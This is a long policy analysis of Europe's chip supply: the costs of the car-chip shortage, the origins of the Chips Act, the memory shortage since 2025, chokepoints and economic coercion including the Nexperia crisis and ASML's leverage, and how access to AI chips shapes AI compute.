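The carmakers' misjudged orders caused the shortage only because demand for electronics was also booming. Otherwise, the capacity they gave up in mid-2020 would have stood idle, and the fabs could have taken them back in the autumn. Because of the boom, a few months of cancelled orders led to more than two years of parts shortages.

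### What the car-chip shortage cost

The European Commission says the shortages cost Europe's car industry more than €100 billion in 2021 and 2022. Its source is Duthoit and Lemerle, who estimated €98.2 billion. They compared European vehicle production in each of those years with production in 2019 and treated the whole gap as lost output. They then multiplied the number of missing vehicles by the average value added per car, which is what the industry adds to the economy after paying for bought-in parts and materials.

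The estimated loss for 2021 was €51.1 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. The €47.1 billion for 2022 was a forecast, published in September of that year, which assumed that production would fall by another 1%. Germany bore almost half of the two-year loss. The total of €98.2 billion includes the United Kingdom, which had already left the EU. Without it, the figure is about €91 billion.

Attributing the whole gap to the chip shortage is the weakest step in the calculation. Duthoit and Lemerle argue that consumers were spending heavily on goods and would have bought as many cars as in 2019 if the cars had been available. But they also say that lockdowns around Shanghai and Russia's invasion of Ukraine held back production in 2022. Some of the loss would have happened even with a full supply of chips, so the €98 billion estimate probably overstates the shortage's effect on carmaking. It also excludes other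 industries.

Lower output did not always mean lower profits for carmakers. Toyota and General Motors made record profits in 2021, partly because scarce cars sold without discounts. The shortage raised prices for car buyers and cut workers' hours. Opel closed its plant at Eisenach in Germany until 2022 and temporarily laid off 1,300 people.

The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the car industry lost $210 billion in revenue worldwide in 2021. Lost revenue includes money that carmakers would have spent on parts, so this figure is not comparable with the European one. According to ITPro's *Auto sector could lose $210 billion this year due to chip shortages*, a senior AlixPartners consultant also described chips as only one of many disruptions, alongside shortages of resin, steel and labour.

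AutoForecast Solutions, another research firm, counted 10.5 million vehicles that carmakers dropped from their 2021 production plans. The Truth About Cars' *Chip Shortage Lambasts Europe, Supply Chains Confront New Problems* (2022) gives that count but warns that chips had become a catch-all excuse for stoppages. Duthoit and Lemerle's worldwide figure is more than 18 million vehicles, but it covers nearly two years and uses 2019 as its baseline. Production plans can be too optimistic, and 2019 may be a poor guide to what people would have bought during a pandemic. The evidence supports a loss of tens of billions of euros for Europe, but it isn't good enough to establish whether chips account for €50 billion or €90 billion.

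Duthoit and Lemerle also tried to show that nearby fabs protect carmakers. They found a strong correlation between a region's share of mature-node capacity and how well its car sales held up. The link is plausible, but their chart doesn't establish it, because it has only five points and mainland China appears in two of them, once alone and once with Taiwan. Lockdowns and incomes also affect car sales.

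### From the shortage to the Chips Act

The shortage reached European politics in January 2021, when Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart to ask for help in getting more car chips from TSMC. In March the Commission set a goal that by 2030 the EU would make 20% of the world's chips by value, and in July it launched an industrial alliance on chips. In September Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a European Chips Act in her annual speech to the European Parliament, citing production lines slowed by a lack of chips. The Commission published its proposal on 8 February 2022. On the same day it asked governments to start monitoring chip supplies without waiting for the law to pass.

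The Act followed the supply disruptions that the Commission now says "prompted" it, but its main ambition is much older. In 2013 Neelie Kroes, then the commissioner for digital policy, said she wanted to double Europe's chip production to around 20% of the world total. In 2018 the Commission approved €1.75 billion in state aid from France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom for a joint microelectronics project. In December 2020, the month of Volkswagen's warning, a group of EU governments that eventually numbered 22 signed a declaration on strengthening Europe's chip industry. They must have negotiated most of it before car plants began to stop. American senators had introduced a bill to subsidise chip factories that June, so Europe also had the prospect of American subsidies to worry about.

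The production goal also did not match the shortage well. The March 2021 target was for cutting-edge chips, but carmakers were waiting for microcontrollers made on old nodes. Duthoit and Lemerle told policymakers in 2022 that Europe had little reason to attract the most advanced foundries and that existing plans to expand production would not solve its problem. They wanted support for industrial and car chips instead. The target would probably have been closer to their advice if the shortage had shaped it.

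Still, the shortage helped move the plan forward. Kroes had the same 20% ambition but no crisis to support it, and Europe's share was still below 10% nearly a decade later. In 2021 ministers could point to closed factories. The Commission moved from announcement to proposal in under five months and skipped its usual impact assessment, citing urgency. The proposal's monitoring and crisis-response measures had no real equivalent in the earlier plans and respond directly to the shortages that hit carmakers.

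The shortage therefore probably explains the Act's timing and crisis measures, while the production target came from an older worry about industrial decline. It is harder to say how much the American subsidies contributed, because they added to the pressure for legislation at the same time as the shortage did. The shortage was mostly over when the Act took effect in September 2023.

### Memory chips since 2025

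The next shortage affects DRAM and NAND flash. NAND flash keeps data when the power is off and provides the storage in phones, laptops and servers.

Companies building AI data centres need HBM for their AI chips and large amounts of ordinary DRAM for the servers around them. They will pay more than phone makers can. According to the European Commission, memory makers have prioritised HBM and server DRAM because the margins are higher, which reduces the supply of other memory and raises its price.

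HBM also takes up more wafer capacity than standard DRAM, about three times as much for the same amount of data, according to Micron. A manufacturer that moved 30 of every 100 DRAM wafers to HBM would lose 30% of its ordinary memory output and gain only a third of that amount in HBM, so its total output, measured in data, would fall by 20%. Starting more wafers would not quickly relieve the shortage, because HBM must also pass through stacking and packaging lines that are themselves short of capacity.

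In February 2026 the consultancy IBS, which the European Commission cites, estimated that current supply could meet 58 to 72% of demand for ordinary DRAM, 56 to 66% for HBM and 75 to 85% for NAND products, depending on the period. These figures may overstate the shortage, since "demand" probably includes some of the double ordering that shortages encourage. Demand also depends on price, and some companies that wanted memory at last year's price have given up at this year's.

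Long contracts make the shortage worse for buyers who don't have one. SK Hynix has agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Samsung is moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year deals, as Chen reported in *Samsung* (2026). Suppose buyers want 100 units, but only 60 are available. If contracts take 30 of those, the remaining buyers want 70 units and can get only 30. A small European maker of medical devices or factory controls is more likely to lack a contract than a large American cloud company.

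*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reported the research firm IDC's latest forecast on 3 December. IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity. It expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, the first year below a billion since 2012. It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% and then 11.2% over the same two years, to 227 million, the lowest total since 2005. The average phone price would rise 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027, to $682.

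Phones priced below $200 account for the whole decline. A Chinese report on the same forecast, 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), reports that IDC cut its 2027 estimate for these phones from 285 million to about 180 million. Makers shipped 533 million of them in 2025, so shipments would fall by about 353 million, while the market as a whole would lose 314 million. Shipments of phones above $200 would therefore rise slightly, presumably because many models that used to cost less than $200 no longer do. This shift also raises the average price, so the $682 figure exaggerates how much more a buyer will pay for the same phone.

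Poorer markets are the worst affected. IDC (2026) forecast in May that shipments for the year would fall by 19% in Central and Eastern Europe, compared with 6.3% in North America, where most buyers choose expensive models. About 40% of the chip users who answered the European Commission's consultation for the new Chips Act said they had faced shortages of some kind in the previous one to two years. Companies with supply problems were probably more likely to reply, so the true share may be lower. The Commission also warns that scarce memory could delay new AI data centres.

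### When memory supply might recover

IDC now expects relief in the second half of 2028, but it has pushed this date back considerably. In February 2026, its analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and phone shipments to grow by 2% that year. They forecast an average phone price of $523 for 2026. By August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) had raised the price forecast to $581 in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. The December forecast has a smaller fall in shipments for 2026 than the August one, but it cuts expected shipments for 2027 by another 72 million phones.

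Samsung said in July that the memory chip shortage would be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and would last through 2028. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Both companies are investing more, but increasingly complex production limits how fast they can add capacity, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026).

Both companies also profit from the belief that memory will stay scarce, because it encourages customers to sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix had record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion in the third quarter (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). This incentive is a reason to treat both companies' forecasts with some suspicion, but the signed contracts show that large customers also expect a long shortage.

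Some observers fear that the shortage will give way to a glut. In July memory-chip shares stopped rising as investors wondered whether spending on AI data centres would lead to too much DRAM. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes this risk. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the American think tank CSIS, also raises the possibility of overcapacity. Memory makers have often built too much capacity in good years and regretted it later.

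New fabs look unlikely to end the shortage soon, because a fab started today will not produce much before 2028. Demand could change faster. If AI companies cut their spending in 2028, the new fabs would open just as orders fell, and the manufacturers would have misjudged demand.

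## Chokepoints and economic coercion

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny supply to others. A government practises economic coercion when it cuts off supply to force another country to change its policy. Unlike in an ordinary shortage, the government chooses the target and the timing, and can restore supply in exchange for concessions.

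### Weaponised interdependence

The best-known theory of how chokepoints enable economic coercion comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). *Weaponized Interdependence* argues that global trade often concentrates power instead of spreading it widely. Many networks grow unevenly because newcomers prefer to join where most others already are, so a few hubs end up with most of the connections. In chip design, for example, designers want the software that the big foundries support, and foundries put most of their effort into supporting the software that most designers use.

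A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or shut others out (the chokepoint effect). After the attacks of September 2001, American officials used records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to trace terrorist money. In 2012 American pressure helped get Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT. Export licences for chip materials can serve both purposes, since the state can refuse a licence and an applicant usually has to name the customer.

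Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub only if it has effective jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions and norms that allow it to use that power. A government whose courts would overturn an export ban is therefore weaker than its companies' market share suggests. China has spent a decade developing the necessary institutions and norms. Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, traces China's present tools of economic coercion to the National Security Law of 2015.

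How badly a cut-off hurts depends largely on time:

days of lost production = days needed to find a replacement − days of stock

Cutting off parts that factories use up every day works within weeks, while a ban on machines mostly limits a rival's growth over years. A carmaker with 20 days' stock of a part loses 70 days of production if it needs 90 days to approve another one. By contrast, a chipmaker barred from buying a new lithography machine can keep running its old ones, so it loses nothing at first.

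Pressure through a chokepoint fails when the target finds a substitute before its stock runs out. It can also fail because the target retaliates by restricting something the other side needs, or because the target cannot make the concession demanded, however much it suffers. Even successful pressure gives every customer who sees it a reason to look for another supplier, so threatening to use a chokepoint may be more effective than using it.

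### Chokepoints behind the fabs

Some of the tightest chokepoints are in the software, machines and materials that chipmakers buy. All the shares below except gallium's come from the European Commission. The replacement times are rough judgements, because the Commission calls most of these inputs hard to replace without saying how long it would take.

| Input | Share of the leading suppliers | Who could restrict it | Likely time to replace |
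|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | About 80%, three firms | United States | Many years for leading-edge chips |
| Lithography machines | About 92%, EU suppliers | Netherlands, United States | A decade or more for the most advanced |
| Photoresists | About 90%, Japanese firms | Japan | Months to years, depending on the type |
| Insulating film for chip packages | About 95%, one Japanese firm | Japan | A year or more |
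| Gallium | Nearly all newly produced metal, China | China | Two to four years |
| Germanium | About 79%, China | China | One to three years |

The three design-software firms are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA. Siemens is German, but its design software largely comes from Mentor Graphics, an American company it bought, so US export law can apply to it too. Engineers use these tools as a connected set from first sketch to final layout, so it is hard to replace just one. The Chinese firm Empyrean mainly serves Chinese customers. The Commission warns that US restrictions on Europe's access to these tools would severely limit Europe's ability to design advanced chips.

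Suppliers develop photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in lithography, together with the fab that will use them, so a rival's product needs long testing even when its chemistry is similar. ABF, the packaging film made by Japan's Ajinomoto, insulates the layers of wiring in the base on which a large processor sits. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, has about 90% of the market for a glass cloth that stops those bases from warping, and two more supply about 93% of the blank plates for the most advanced lithography masks. Japan could in principle restrict exports of all these materials, but it is a close partner of the EU, and a fire or an earthquake is probably a bigger risk to European buyers than an export ban.

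Gallium and germanium are different because the technology is old and China is the country likely to restrict supply. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of alumina, the raw material of aluminium, and much of the world's germanium comes from zinc. Europe has refineries that could produce both, but cheap Chinese metal gives them little reason to install the equipment. The Commission thinks finding other sources is more feasible for germanium than for gallium. It also puts the EU's reliance on China for gallium in integrated circuits at "around 70%", but this looks like a slip, because the same sentence assigns the rest to LEDs and solar panels. The figure is probably the share of gallium used in integrated circuits.

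Process gases get less attention, but over half of the EU's sources of specialised gases for electronics depend heavily on China. According to the Commission, a fab that changes its supplier, or sometimes just the type of cylinder, may need several weeks to months to test the gas again.

### Japan, China and the United States use their chokepoints

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three chip and display materials to South Korea, including some photoresists and hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning. Japan cited security concerns, while South Korea considered the measure retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour. Spot prices for DRAM rose for a few weeks, but Japan granted licences and South Korean fabs kept running. South Korean companies soon bought much more hydrogen fluoride at home, since it was the easiest of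 the three materials to copy, and Japanese exporters lost business. They had less success replacing the most advanced photoresists, for which South Korea continued to depend on Japanese firms. The economic pressure did not win Japan the dispute, and it lifted the measure in 2023 after relations improved.

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023. Many people saw this as a response to Western limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, some of which the Netherlands had just tightened. Recorded exports stopped that month while companies waited for licences, then resumed at a lower level. According to a European Commission estimate from a 2024 market report, the controls raised prices by around 20%, but prices in Europe later more than doubled. A chip contains so little gallium that even doubling the metal's price adds little to the chip's cost. The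 danger is that makers of radar or power chips might be unable to get any gallium.

In December 2024 China went further and banned sales of both metals to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025, after a trade truce. People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported on 25 November that the suspension had been extended to 27 January 2027. A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The suspension covers only exports to the United States, so it does not ease the 2023 licence requirements for European buyers.

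In May 2025 the United States told suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to serve customers in China. Synopsys halted sales there and suspended its financial forecasts. Siemens, a European company, also restricted access. China used its own chokepoint, rare-earth metals, to get the requirement removed. Washington withdrew it in early July as part of a deal in which China was to allow more exports of the metals. The requirement was more a bargaining tool than a blockade. It lasted about six weeks, too short to stop much design work, since engineers could often carry on with the software they had.

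None of these three measures closed a large chip factory. Japan and China required licences, which let them adjust the pressure and deny that there was a ban. The targets were also rich countries with stockpiles, other suppliers or some means of retaliation. The United States has kept its controls on advanced AI chips for much longer, but those aim to hold back China's technology, so they do not depend on China giving in.

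### How the Nexperia crisis unfolded

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts at its fabs in Hamburg and Manchester. It was once part of the Dutch electronics company Philips and is still based in Nijmegen. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than CNY 30 billion (about $4.5 billion). According to SOAS China Institute's *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025), Europeans regarded the purchase as fairly low-risk because nobody saw mature chips as a security concern.

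Before the crisis, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from its packaging and test plant in Dongguan, southern China, the head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026). The company ships more than 110 billion parts a year, so the plant must have shipped roughly 200 million a day.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law that no minister had invoked since 1952. He used this national law instead of the EU's crisis powers. The order let him block or reverse decisions at Nexperia that could harm the company or Europe's chip supply, but it did not restrict normal production. This power was a veto, although many reports said that the government had seized the company.

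The bigger change of control came from a court. On 1 October, members of Nexperia's board asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to intervene. The same day, the court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. It also appointed an outside director with the deciding vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owns the shares but cannot vote with them.

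China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's sites in China. Nexperia could still make wafers in Europe, but most of its finished chips could not leave Dongguan. Carmakers that had paid little attention to diodes found they had only weeks' worth in stock. On 26 October Nexperia stopped sending wafers to its Chinese unit, so each half of the company was now withholding supplies the other needed.

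Europe's carmakers warned of imminent stoppages. Honda cut production in North America in the autumn, and in December it announced halts at plants in Japan and China. The European Commission cites an estimate of €5 billion in lost output, about a twentieth of what Duthoit and Lemerle attributed to the earlier car-chip shortage. The estimate comes from a press report with a headline about carmakers bracing for a crisis, so it may be a forecast rather than a count of actual losses.

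Relief came from a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping at the end of October, in which no European government took part. The two agreed a one-year truce in their trade war, and on 1 November China said it would exempt some Nexperia exports. WorldECR (2025) reported that the exemptions covered exports for civilian use. Nexperia welcomed them in its *Update on company developments* (2025) but said its normal supply chain had not returned. On 19 November, after two days of talks in Beijing, Karremans suspended his order as a "constructive step".

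### The Dutch, Wingtech and Chinese accounts

The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses Zhang of improperly moving Nexperia's production assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. It says the minister acted to keep the company's products available to Europe in an emergency. The government denies any part in Zhang's suspension. *Europe's chip crisis* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm CMS, adds that Nexperia had been negotiating safeguards with the ministry since 2023 and that the ministry believed the company was breaking them.

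Wingtech says the Dutch took away its property because it is Chinese. When the court kept its measures in place in February 2026, Wingtech called the ruling "self-contradictory and logically flawed" and said the ruling relied on false information, Tang reports in *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case*. Wingtech wants the measures lifted without conditions and argues that the temporary managers are the ones breaking up the company.

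The Chinese commerce ministry, MOFCOM, also blames the Dutch order and the court for the crisis. It says Nexperia's decision to stop supplying wafers on 26 October obstructed production in China, and presents the 1 November exemptions as a responsible attempt to repair damage the Netherlands had caused.

The timing counts against part of the Chinese account. China had blocked exports about three weeks before the wafers stopped, so the wafer decision cannot have started the shortage, though it probably prolonged it. Nexperia also says that it shipped wafers to China throughout October, that its Chinese unit refused to pay for them, and that the unit had enough stock for several months. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim about stocks.

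The Dutch account is weakest on the question of American pressure. Court papers described in DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) show that US officials told the Netherlands in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed. Wingtech was already on an American trade blacklist. On 30 September, the date of the Dutch order, the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which extended such restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a blacklisted firm. The Dutch government has acknowledged seeking an exemption for Nexperia. It therefore had more than one reason to want Zhang removed, though this does not show that its complaints about him were a pretext.

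On 11 February 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave the complaints some support and ordered an investigation at Nexperia. In its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the court found valid reasons to doubt how the company had been run. It said managers had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It also found indications that Zhang had changed strategy without consultation because sanctions were coming, dropped agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. The investigation will also cover the split that followed the court's own measures. The court has not yet found mismanagement, and it did not rule on whether the minister was right to intervene.

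### Nexperia at the end of 2026

The two halves of Nexperia still operate separately, and their dispute has moved into courts that do not recognise each other's orders. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers for CNY 8 billion in a Dongguan court, which froze about CNY 2.1 billion of assets in August. In July the Dutch and Chinese governments agreed to encourage talks between the companies, according to China's account in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for damages it puts at $2 billion. A court in The Hague also barred the Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment inside the EU to limit Nexperia's patent rights, as Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reported.

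On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech intends to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China. The court-appointed officials may now ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says an earlier plan would have left it the Chinese companies and given outside investors control of everything else. The officials deny preparing to divide the group. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thinks a reunion is possible, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

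The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If the suspension lapses, the rule could cover Nexperia for as long as Wingtech owns at least half of it. The officials say returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company because of export controls. Their search for investors would make sense for the same reason.

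### What Nexperia tests

The Nexperia case challenges the argument that Europe becomes safer by making more of its own chips. The wafers came from Europe and the company had its headquarters in the Netherlands, but neither helped carmakers whose diodes were in Dongguan. Because the plant was in China, it was under Chinese jurisdiction, which mattered more than who owned it.

The parts were also simple. Even common technology can become a chokepoint if buyers hold little stock and need months to approve a substitute. Many companies make diodes, but few could replace hundreds of millions of them in a month, in the exact versions that carmakers had tested. In *Chained to China* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, shares the European Commission's worry about a glut of Chinese mature-node chips. But China's leverage in the Nexperia case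 came from decisions about where to package chips, not from Nexperia losing out to cheap rivals.

The crisis also began with a European government's decision, although China chose to respond by stopping exports. The Dutch minister wanted to ensure that Europe could get Nexperia's products in an emergency, but within weeks it had lost access to them. *When the chips are down*, a policy alert from the European Council on Foreign Relations, warned at the time that the intervention risked this result. Its criticism is fair with regard to preparation, since there is no public sign that the ministry had arranged alternative packaging or asked carmakers to build up stocks before it acted.

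Doing nothing may not have been safer. The other directors had considered going to court before the minister intervened, so Zhang might have lost his post anyway and China might have reacted the same way. If he had stayed, Nexperia could have lost American customers, and more of its production might have moved to China. The minister had a real problem, and it is not yet clear from the evidence whether his order made it better or worse.

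The export block had mixed results as coercion. It frightened carmakers almost at once, and the Netherlands suspended its order. But China had begun easing the block more than two weeks before the suspension, after its deal with the United States, so the Dutch concession cannot have prompted the first relief. Wingtech also failed to regain control, which was what China most wanted. The minister could not offer this because it depended on a court that the Dutch government could not instruct.

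Using the chokepoint has since weakened it. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, and Tilger reports extra demand from customers who want a supply chain without China. The Chinese unit has also been replacing European wafers. It began looking for alternatives in late 2025, started trial production with Chinese partners in July and August 2026, and expects its three main product lines to be independent of foreign wafers by the end of the year. This account comes from the unit's head, who has reason to sound confident, and Yicai Global also heard that rivals had taken some of the unit's customers. Still, it suggests that replacing a supply of simple chips takes about a year, whereas most of the harm to carmakers came in the first few months.

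The substitution may have freed Nexperia's European business from dependence on Dongguan, but the business may now face a cheaper competitor there that has years of Nexperia's experience. The Chinese unit now uses larger wafers, each of which yields more than twice as many chips, and it has cut some prices.

### How much leverage ASML gives Europe

Europe's strongest chokepoint is ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines can make chips at about the 7 nm node if a fab exposes the same layer several times, but this is slower and costs more. Nikon and Canon of Japan make older kinds of lithography machine, but neither sells an EUV model. A rival with a copy of ASML's design would still need suppliers with rare skills, such as Zeiss of Germany, which makes ASML's mirrors.

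ASML therefore easily meets the first half of Farrell and Newman's test, but its monopoly would give Europe little leverage in most of the disputes it is likely to have. The natural customers for ASML's EUV machines are TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel. Europe needs their chips, so refusing to sell to them would eventually reduce Europe's own supply. A ban would also work slowly, because it would affect a chipmaker mainly when it tried to expand, whereas carmakers had only weeks to respond during the Nexperia crisis.

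The Netherlands has already used much of its leverage over China. It has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine there, and since September 2023 it has required licences for the more advanced deep ultraviolet models. It could still restrict sales of older machines, or spare parts and repairs for the many machines Chinese fabs already own. Stopping repairs would hurt those fabs sooner than stopping sales. It would also cost ASML revenue in one of its largest markets and could prompt China to stop exporting something Europe needs, perhaps gallium or rare-earth metals. The Dutch government did not publicly threaten such restrictions in the dispute over Nexperia.

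American rules limit how far Europe can use ASML as it chooses. ASML's machines contain American parts and technology, including EUV light sources developed in San Diego. The United States claims the right to control foreign products with enough American content. In October 2023 it extended that claim to certain lithography machines with any American content, if they were going to advanced fabs in China and the exporting country had no equivalent controls. The Dutch government could keep formal control over ASML's licences by adopting rules that Washington accepted. American officials had also spent years pressing the Dutch government to refuse the EUV licence.

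Coercion works by offering relief as well as causing pain. The Netherlands could not have offered China an EUV machine in return for Nexperia's chips without American consent. It is freer to refuse sales than to permit them, but refusing to sell to American companies would put at risk ASML's supply of parts and Europe's access to design software and AI chips. The European Commission accepts that lithography is a strong lever but says that using it depends on coordination with the United States. SWIFT was in a similar position in 2012. It was based in Belgium and subject to European law, yet Washington had a large say in who could use it.

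Europe also has no single authority that decides when to use its chokepoints. The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, and the Netherlands would suffer much of the harm if China retaliated against Dutch companies. A German carmaker short of diodes might want the Dutch government to threaten to restrict ASML's exports to China, but Dutch ministers would have to decide whether the threat was worth the risk.

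Apart from lithography machines, Europe has little chipmaking equipment to bargain with. According to the Commission, American suppliers have about 40% of the market for front-end equipment, Japanese firms 28% and South Korean firms 24%, which leaves the EU with less than 10%. These figures presumably exclude lithography, since ASML's sales alone would give the EU a much larger share.

Europe also has a less well-known source of influence in chemicals. Merck of Germany and Air Liquide of France together supply over half of the world's advanced precursors, the compounds fabs use to grow films a few atoms thick. EU policy now aims to hold supply-chain steps like these, a goal it calls indispensability. Fabs use up precursors every day, so a cut-off would hurt them sooner than a ban on new machines. However, Chinese suppliers are already expanding, and a European threat would give customers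 a reason to switch to them faster.

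## How access to advanced chips affects AI capability

Europe cannot easily use ASML as leverage against the United States, partly because it needs American AI chips. Those chips provide compute, the amount of calculation available for training and running AI models. With more compute, a developer can train larger models, test more ideas and run more copies of a finished model. The European Commission warns that without AI chips designed and made in the EU, Europe could miss out on future markets such as drones, robots and self-driving vehicles. The link between chips and AI capability is well established, but it does not prove that a region has to make its own chips.

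### What limits an AI chip

A chip's peak speed depends mostly on how many arithmetic circuits fit on it, so AI chips benefit from the denser transistors of newer nodes. Nvidia's H100 can do about a million billion (10^15) operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that developers have commonly used for training.

An H100 chip reaches its top speed only if data arrives fast enough. It reads about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so it must do around 300 operations on every byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Training can achieve this because the chip processes large batches of text together. When the chip answers a single user, it must read the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) to produce each token (a word or part of a word). It does only about one operation per byte, which leaves its arithmetic circuits idle more than 99%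 of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by answering hundreds of users together, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Even with this batching, faster memory usually lets the same chip produce more answers.

Large models run on many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly. If the links between chips are slow, or one chip fails, the others wait. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that a job achieves, is commonly between 30 and 50% for large training runs. A developer with 100,000 badly connected chips may get less done than one with 60,000 well-connected ones.

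### The size of a training run

The compute spent on training a model is:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

For 100,000 chips like the H100, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A run of about 3 × 10^26 operations could therefore train a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens.

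The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The example run uses about 30 times as many operations and would pass the threshold in under three days. About 3,200 of the same chips could reach it in 90 days, so many organisations that could not afford 100,000 chips could still reach the threshold.

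Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists the training run for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Newer models have probably used more, but developers seldom publish the figure.

The formula measures the compute used to train a model, not the model's quality. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get very different models, because data and training methods matter too. The formula also leaves out experiments done before the training run.

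### Experiments and agents

Before a large training run, researchers test new methods on smaller models. A team with ten times the compute can test more methods, or test them on models closer to full size, where the results are more reliable. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes compute as essential for these experiments as well as for large-scale training.

Running a finished model, known as inference, takes compute as well. AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and testing software, use far more tokens than a short chat. The number that can work at once is roughly:

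agents at once = tokens per second from all chips ÷ tokens per second each agent uses

A country that never trains a leading model may still want a great deal of compute, because the available chips limit how much work its companies can give to AI. For illustration, if each of 100,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second and each agent used 50 tokens a second, two million agents could work at the same time. Real speeds vary a lot with the model.

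The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which have improved in newer chip models. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be outpacing supply by a wide margin.

### Where the compute is

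The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including the EU.

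The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) estimates that the EU had about 4% of the capacity of the AI computing clusters Epoch AI had recorded by July 2025. The United States had 69% and China 18%, though the Chinese figure is a lower bound. The EU's recorded clusters together matched about 85,000 H100s, fewer than in the training example above. The records cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI compute, so a few missing European sites could change the EU's share noticeably.

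Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates from public information about data centres that Europe has about 5% of the world's compute. This figure includes the United Kingdom and Norway, so the EU's own share is probably lower. Europe 2031 is a scenario project that advocates building much more compute in Europe, but its estimate is close to the Federal Reserve's. The forecast puts Europe's share of the world economy at about 25%, five times its share of compute.

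Estimates for China differ more, partly because they use different units. Europe 2031 puts China's share of AI compute at 11.5% measured by electricity use but only about 5% measured by performance, because Chinese chips do fewer calculations per watt.

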